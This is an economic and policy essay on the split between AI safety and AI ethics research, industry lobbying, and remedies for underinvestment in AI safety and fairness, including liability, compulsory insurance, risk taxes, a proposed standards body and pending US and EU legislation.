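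The two fields are separate, but less so than that figure suggests. Just over half of the researchers with two or more papers in the collection had published on both subjects. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own group, and ethics specialists had 68.2%, so the overall figure depends a good deal on how the study counts everyone else. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from any divide. The clearest sign of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers could be linked through five or fewer collaborations, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

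In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from company laboratories and other safety groups. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

| | Papers | What they do |
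|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% | Largely ignore the other field's arguments |
| Coexistence | 72 papers | Mention both sets of concerns side by side |
| Bridging | 59 papers | Work through disagreements and combine ideas |
| Confrontation | 32 papers | Reject the other field's approach |

Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, though it may be common in newspapers, and it comes mostly from the ethics side. About 1.5% of ethics papers confronted safety research, while 0.3% of safety papers confronted ethics research. This is roughly what one would expect if ethics researchers thought they were losing a contest for money and attention, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

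"Disengagement" is a loaded word for most of these papers. A paper on detecting outliers in data has no particular reason to discuss justice, so leaving it out may not be a refusal to engage. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved partly because the researchers changed some of their ratings after reading the model's explanations. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind, a small example of how hard it is to study this industry from outside it.

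Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found a lot of common ground between AI safety and AI ethics. Both fields study unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data, weak governance, malicious use and why models are hard to interpret. They often want the same thing for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want access to a model to check whether it treats women fairly, while a safety researcher may want it to check whether the model lies. Neither field therefore gains by defeating the other on access to models or funding for independent testing.

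### Which agenda suits the industry?

A company has some reasons to prefer talk of catastrophe. Such talk makes its product sound powerful and concerns future models, whereas a rule against bias could require the company to pay to fix a product already on sale. There is some evidence of this preference in xAI's response to the European Union's 2025 voluntary code for general-purpose AI. The company signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

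But the industry has opposed laws based on warnings of catastrophe, which it should at least tolerate if those warnings are a useful distraction. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against a man whose best-known law concerns catastrophic risk. Rules on bias have met similar resistance, including xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law. Companies seem to object to expensive rules of either kind, and they can most easily accept the part of each agenda that their customers already pay for.

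The industry isn't united, however, and the safety agenda has an advantage because one frontier developer and several rich donors will pay to promote it. By Gage's account, the AI ethics camp has influence but spent nothing on the elections. No large AI company has made fairness its main political cause, so ethics researchers can lose ground even if nobody is trying to distract from their work. This version of the complaint, which rests on unequal funding, is more convincing than the usual one and doesn't require safety researchers to be insincere.

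### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and described it as the industry's main point of contact within government.

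Politics explains the timing of the British change better than lobbying does. The change does appear to fit the distraction argument, because the institute stopped working on bias but kept working on catastrophic risks, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. But three days earlier, the US vice president, JD Vance, had warned European governments at a summit in Paris against regulating AI too heavily, and Britain wanted good relations with the new administration. In Washington, "safety" had become an unwelcome word, and the White House issued its order against "woke AI" in July. If the industry's supposed interest in talk of extinction had driven these decisions, the American institute would have had no reason to drop the word "safety".

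Only work on weapons and hacking, which governments regard as national security, survived in both countries. That work is close to a public good, and voters of every party want it. Bias in hiring harms a smaller group, and protecting that group had become a partisan issue. The safety agenda therefore lasted longest where it overlapped with defence rather than where it was most useful to companies.

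### What changed after September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Rubio-Licht wrote that the Trump administration didn't believe AI posed the kind of risks the industry was warning about. Two weeks later, the president hosted six companies as they signed an accord on safety controls and audits. By then, leading developers had called for a slower pace, and company insiders had publicly warned of disaster. Loss of control of AI, which many politicians had treated as science fiction, had become an ordinary subject of political debate.

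The companies were spending record amounts on lobbying and, digi.no reports, trying to limit regulation, so lobbying doesn't explain well why the debate moved the other way. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the timing better, since it gave politicians a real event to discuss, but it wasn't the only cause. An essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to begin talks about a shared standards body before the September alarm.

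The election results came too late to explain what happened in September, but politicians already had access to polls. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for federal office or state governor, according to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). On election day, Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and local voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

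Those votes are weaker evidence about AI safety than they seem. A data centre brings noise and higher electricity bills to one town, so its opponents are a small group with a lot at stake, which Olson would expect to organise well, whereas the people a safer model protects are spread across the world. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters said this of issues such as corruption and the cost of living. The poll also asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so its results don't show how many voters had catastrophe or bias in mind.

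Industry influence is easier to see in the form of the government's response than in its direction. Six companies negotiated a voluntary accord with the White House that set no speed limit, while the public, however worried, had no representative in the talks. Researchers could test this influence by comparing early drafts of the accord and of the bills in Congress with the final texts, and checking which changes companies had requested. If lobbyists mostly altered thresholds, deadlines and penalties after an incident had made some kind of rule inevitable, then companies would shape much of the content of the rules, even though incidents and public opinion determine whether governments act.

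## What could supply the missing safety and fairness

Closing the developer gap would raise developers' profits, so its remedies help companies coordinate. The remedies for the society gap change what companies must do or pay, because closing it would cost them money. Fairness often needs a different approach because some of its aims are rights.

### Common rules

When a rule binds every developer, one that obeys it needn't fear losing customers to a less careful rival. The leading developers seem to want such a rule. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a detailed case for regulating the most capable models, all within five weeks in the summer of 2026.

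A stricter rule closes more of the gap in safety spending. In the example of the four developers, requiring each to spend 4 on safety closes the developer gap, and requiring each to spend 25 closes the society gap too. The same inspectors could enforce either figure, though developers would lobby for the lower one. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress.

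### Agreements and competition law

Developers could also write rules for themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways they could cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing together if a model crosses a danger threshold.

US competition law makes some of this cooperation risky, because it restricts agreements between competitors that limit output, fix prices or divide up a market. A joint pause limits output by design, and joint testing may reveal a rival's launch date. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter developers from cooperating even when the law would allow it. In 2024, US agencies also withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less information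 about what the law allows.

Legal suspicion of agreements between competitors is partly justified. Suppose the four developers agree to delay their next models by six months. Customers lose $8 billion in benefits, and the developers gain $1 billion because they can keep selling their old models at full price. The world is $13 billion better off if the delay prevents $20 billion of expected harm to outsiders, but $7 billion worse off if it prevents none. The developers sign the agreement in both cases, because their joint profit excludes both their customers' losses and the harm to outsiders. An agreement can therefore raise prices without closing the society gap.

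Felstead suggests protecting safety cooperation with laws modelled on existing ones. Since 1984, for example, companies that register a joint research venture with the US government have faced only ordinary damages in competition cases, instead of the usual triple damages. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats, and a draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would extend it to 2035. A similar exemption for accident reports and testing methods would pose little risk to competition, since companies can share both without discussing prices. A pause needs closer supervision, but a government that thinks one is worthwhile can order it, and companies that obey aren't colluding.

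### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the supervision of a government agency. The AI version would work as follows:

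1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and wherever its developer is based.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
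4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Models below the threshold would be exempt, which would protect start-ups. Industry would pay most of the cost. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The plan then lost its government partner. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and to launch by early 2027. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, adds that the White House had drafted an executive order on a joint body, but work on it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The companies' version, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and specify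 how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

Without the government, the body could not make membership compulsory, which is what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business, whereas a developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models. 李 also reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to smaller competitors.

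A body that developers fund and run will probably aim for roughly what maximises their combined profit. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept a similar offer from the companies, provided that government and civil society help set the standards and that the standards are enforceable. In a letter to US senators, the campaign group ARI and organisations including Consumer Reports went further, asking that the government set the standards instead of the companies (ARI, 2026).

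### Liability and its limit

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Officials don't have to decide which safeguards are worthwhile, because the company can compare the cost of each safeguard with the damages it would avoid paying. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability does less to discourage harm when the damages would exceed the company's assets.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance.

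| Damage from the accident | Most the developer can pay | Safeguard's yearly value to victims | Its yearly value to the developer | Incentive lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | 90% |
| $4 trillion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | 99% |

In the first row, the safeguard costs more than it saves, and the developer is right not to buy it. In the other two, the safeguard is well worth the money, but the developer still doesn't buy it because its own loss is the same in all three. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The real incentive is even weaker if victims can't prove whose system hurt them.

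Some proposals deal with the problem of proof. A House Democrat's draft, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, though they still couldn't collect money a developer doesn't have.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts charge developers for the uncollectable part in advance, by awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. If one in a hundred accidents of a certain kind would cost $400 billion, and the developer above could not pay $360 billion of that, a court would add a hundredth of the unpaid amount, $3.6 billion, to the damages for each smaller accident. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how bad they might have been.

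### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay in advance for the risk of a disaster whose damage it could never afford. Suppose an accident would cause $400 billion of damage, and the law requires the developer to insure against the first $100 billion. An insurer that sets the premium at its expected loss would charge $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The safeguard costs less than the $500 million saving, so the developer buys it.

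This depends on the insurer knowing whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't tell, it charges the same premium either way. For accidents that cost less than $100 billion, the developer then gains nothing by being careful, because the insurer pays for everything. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can leave a company less careful than it would be without insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025 by Cristian Trout, asks when insurers' pressure for safety outweighs moral hazard. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because neither the market nor ordinary liability gives companies enough reason to prevent them. He finds less room in small accidents and faulty products. Whether insurers achieve these improvements depends on how hard they work to reduce losses. They have sometimes audited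 companies, spread good practices and funded safety research. In other cases they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance.

Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The requirement would lead a few major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A single insurer wouldn't need to underprice to beat competitors. Developers couldn't satisfy the requirement with a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the risk would never leave the company. Trout doesn't expect a shared insurer to appear without a law. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

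American nuclear power already has a version of this arrangement. Reactor owners must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Damage beyond that amount falls on the public unless Congress provides the money. The same would be true of any AI scheme that covered less than the worst case.

### Taxes on risk

A tax on risk is due whether or not an accident happens, so a company can't escape it by going bankrupt afterwards. In theory, the right tax equals the expected harm to others. If a training run raises the chance of a $4 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, the tax is $400 million, and the developer will reduce the risk whenever doing so costs less than the tax it saves. But nobody can measure that probability, and if it is really one in 1,000, the tax should be $4 billion.

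Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to design a risk tax that works without a government to impose it. A "matchmaker" arranges deals in which two developers share data or computing power. Because each deal speeds up the race, the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the lost time and spends the money on alignment research. The fee is

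r = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D

where λ is how fast safety research progresses, τ is how long it has before deployment, k is the factor by which the deal multiplies the developers' value, μ is how fast that value grows and D is the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose λ is 0.2, τ is 5 years, μ is 0.5, the deal adds 1% to the developers' value and a catastrophe would cost $4 trillion. The deal then brings deployment forward by 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Each year of waiting would raise the chance of a safe outcome by about 7.4 percentage points, so two weeks are worth 0.29 points, and the fee is about $12 billion.

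Two developers together worth $1 trillion would gain only $10 billion from this deal, so they wouldn't use the matchmaker to make it. That is the right result if the deal does more harm than good, but forgoing the deal raises no money for research. Or they might make the deal privately to avoid the fee. Kapelko assumes that private deals cost more than the fee and that a developer caught making one would lose access to later deals.

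In the model, enough funding for safety research eventually stops developers from racing when they expect to be worse off for it. The proof requires that the research doesn't also make AI more capable. If too much of it does, arranging more deals only speeds up the race, so safety-washing, or presenting capabilities research as safety research, could cause the tax to subsidize the danger.

### Paying for knowledge

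Liability and taxes give developers little reason to publish what they learn, but a subsidy can make shared research worthwhile for them. Suppose an experiment costs $5 million and would be worth $3 million to the company that ran it but $30 million to society as a whole. A subsidy of a little over $2 million would be enough for the company to run it. Subsidies are better suited to shared research than to a company's own safeguards, because paying for safeguards would reward the developer for creating the risk. To discourage safety-washing, a funder should require publication and check what readers could build with the research.

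Public institutes can do the research and testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is about £66 million a year. Congress allotted up to $10 million for 2026 to the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spend on federal lobbying in six months. 李 reports that some of the people planning the industry's standards authority doubt CAISI has enough resources for the tests frontier models now need.

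In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that people place on small reductions in their own risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them would together want $10 million for one expected death. US agencies use figures of about that size. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of output a year.

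That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Risk over 20 years | Share of the risk that spending removes | Most worth spending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 5.8% of output |
| 1% | A tenth | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | A tenth | 0.06% |
| 10% | A tenth | 5.8% |

Jones's model also allows for diminishing returns, since the first billion dollars should achieve more than the hundredth. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk from covid-19 of roughly 0.3%.

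One percent of US output is about $300 billion, or 30,000 times CAISI's allotment. What the money would buy is the least certain part of the calculation. If only a few hundred people can do useful alignment research, a sudden $300 billion would mostly raise their salaries. But much of the sum could be output lost to delay, as it was with covid-19, and delay doesn't require more researchers. The gap is so wide that current budgets look too small even if Jones's figure is a hundred times too high.

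### Fairness

A tax on harm lets a company cause the harm as long as it pays. That is reasonable for factory smoke, where a reduction in one place makes up for an increase in another, but it suits discrimination poorly. If an employer owed $1,000 for each woman its software wrongly rejected, and fixing the fault cost $1,500 per woman, it would pay the tax and leave the fault in place. If equal treatment is a right, the employer should not be able to pay to violate it. Charges can also weaken people's sense of obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

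Anti-discrimination law forbids employers to discriminate, including through hiring software. Under a long-standing US guideline, a hiring method draws suspicion if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If software selects 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 67%, and the employer may have to show that the method is necessary for the job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue, and some have sued Workday.

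A minimum performance standard suits problems of quality, such as the screening software that missed more cancers in one group. A floor of 85% for every group avoids levelling down, and a regulator can check it without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Subsidies can also help by funding public collections of Scottish voices or varied medical scans, which are useful to every developer and leave no one worse off.

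Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. A public hospital network could refuse any screening software that didn't meet the minimum standard, and the vendor might then sell the better version to private hospitals as well. Purchasing rules need no new regulator, but they don't cover products the state never buys. A new government can also reverse them quickly, as the 2025 order on "woke AI" showed.

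### The bills in Congress and the EU's powers

In early December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or circulating in draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act is already in force.

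| | Developer gap | Society gap |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Regulator may limit how fast any developer's capabilities grow | Government safety standards, government testers inside companies, liability to third parties |
| **MONITOR Act** | No developer may release an advanced model without approval | Government decides what is safe enough, using independent testers |
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Independent evaluation gives developers evidence about their rivals | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
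| **EU AI Act** | Same duties for every developer selling powerful models in the EU | European Commission can test models, restrict sales and impose fines |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address both gaps. Hashim and colleagues think its limits on growth would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, which none of the earlier bills addressed. It would also add civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would largely let developers set the required level of safety, so it would do more to build trust between them than to protect the public. A narrower bill, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers to be able to slow or shut down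 their most powerful systems.

None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, though the June draft would have. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September plan that also would have overridden state laws, in return for new federal powers.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking a rule before anyone is hurt and while the company can still pay, so fines usefully supplement liability, which fails when the damage is largest. The AI Act also sets duties for hiring software, including checking data for bias, though the Commission proposed in 2025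 to postpone them. The three American bills are mainly about dangerous models.

### The case against intervention

Safety rules can delay benefits as well as harms. If new AI-designed medicines would save 200,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by about 1 in 80,000. It could easily do so if it gave researchers time to fix a serious flaw, but not if it was spent on paperwork. The harm from delay is much more likely to outweigh the benefit of rules that only prevent ordinary errors.

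American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes US policy as shifting between the "precautionary principle", which favours intervening before harm is proved, and "permissionless innovation", which lets companies build first. The second approach suits correctable errors but not irreversible disasters.

Governments also make mistakes. They may require tests that no longer suit current models or, as Laufer and colleagues showed, set a rule so weak that it reduces safety. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. A rule can also be too strict. In the example of the four developers, society's net benefit is 19 without a rule and 100 at the ideal spending of 100. It falls back to 19 only when spending reaches 361, so a regulator could demand more than three times the ideal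 amount and still do better than no rule. Real regulators have less room for error, because the example leaves out delayed benefits and the chance that developers will leave the market.

The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. A national rule doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so it could shift customers to them, just as a pause by one careful developer could shift customers to its rivals. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Access to American customers may be reason enough for a company that wants to sell in the United States. But it gives the United States no leverage over a model that its developer uses only at home, or over one that anyone can download, and an accident with either could still do harm in other countries.

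Foreign competition affects some remedies more than others. A limit on the speed of development loses much of its value if a close rival abroad ignores it, so governments would need an agreement with China, which has called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States. A requirement to protect models from theft, by contrast, makes it harder for a foreign rival to catch up. Published safety research helps wherever developers use it, and fair hiring software protects American applicants whatever Chinese companies do.
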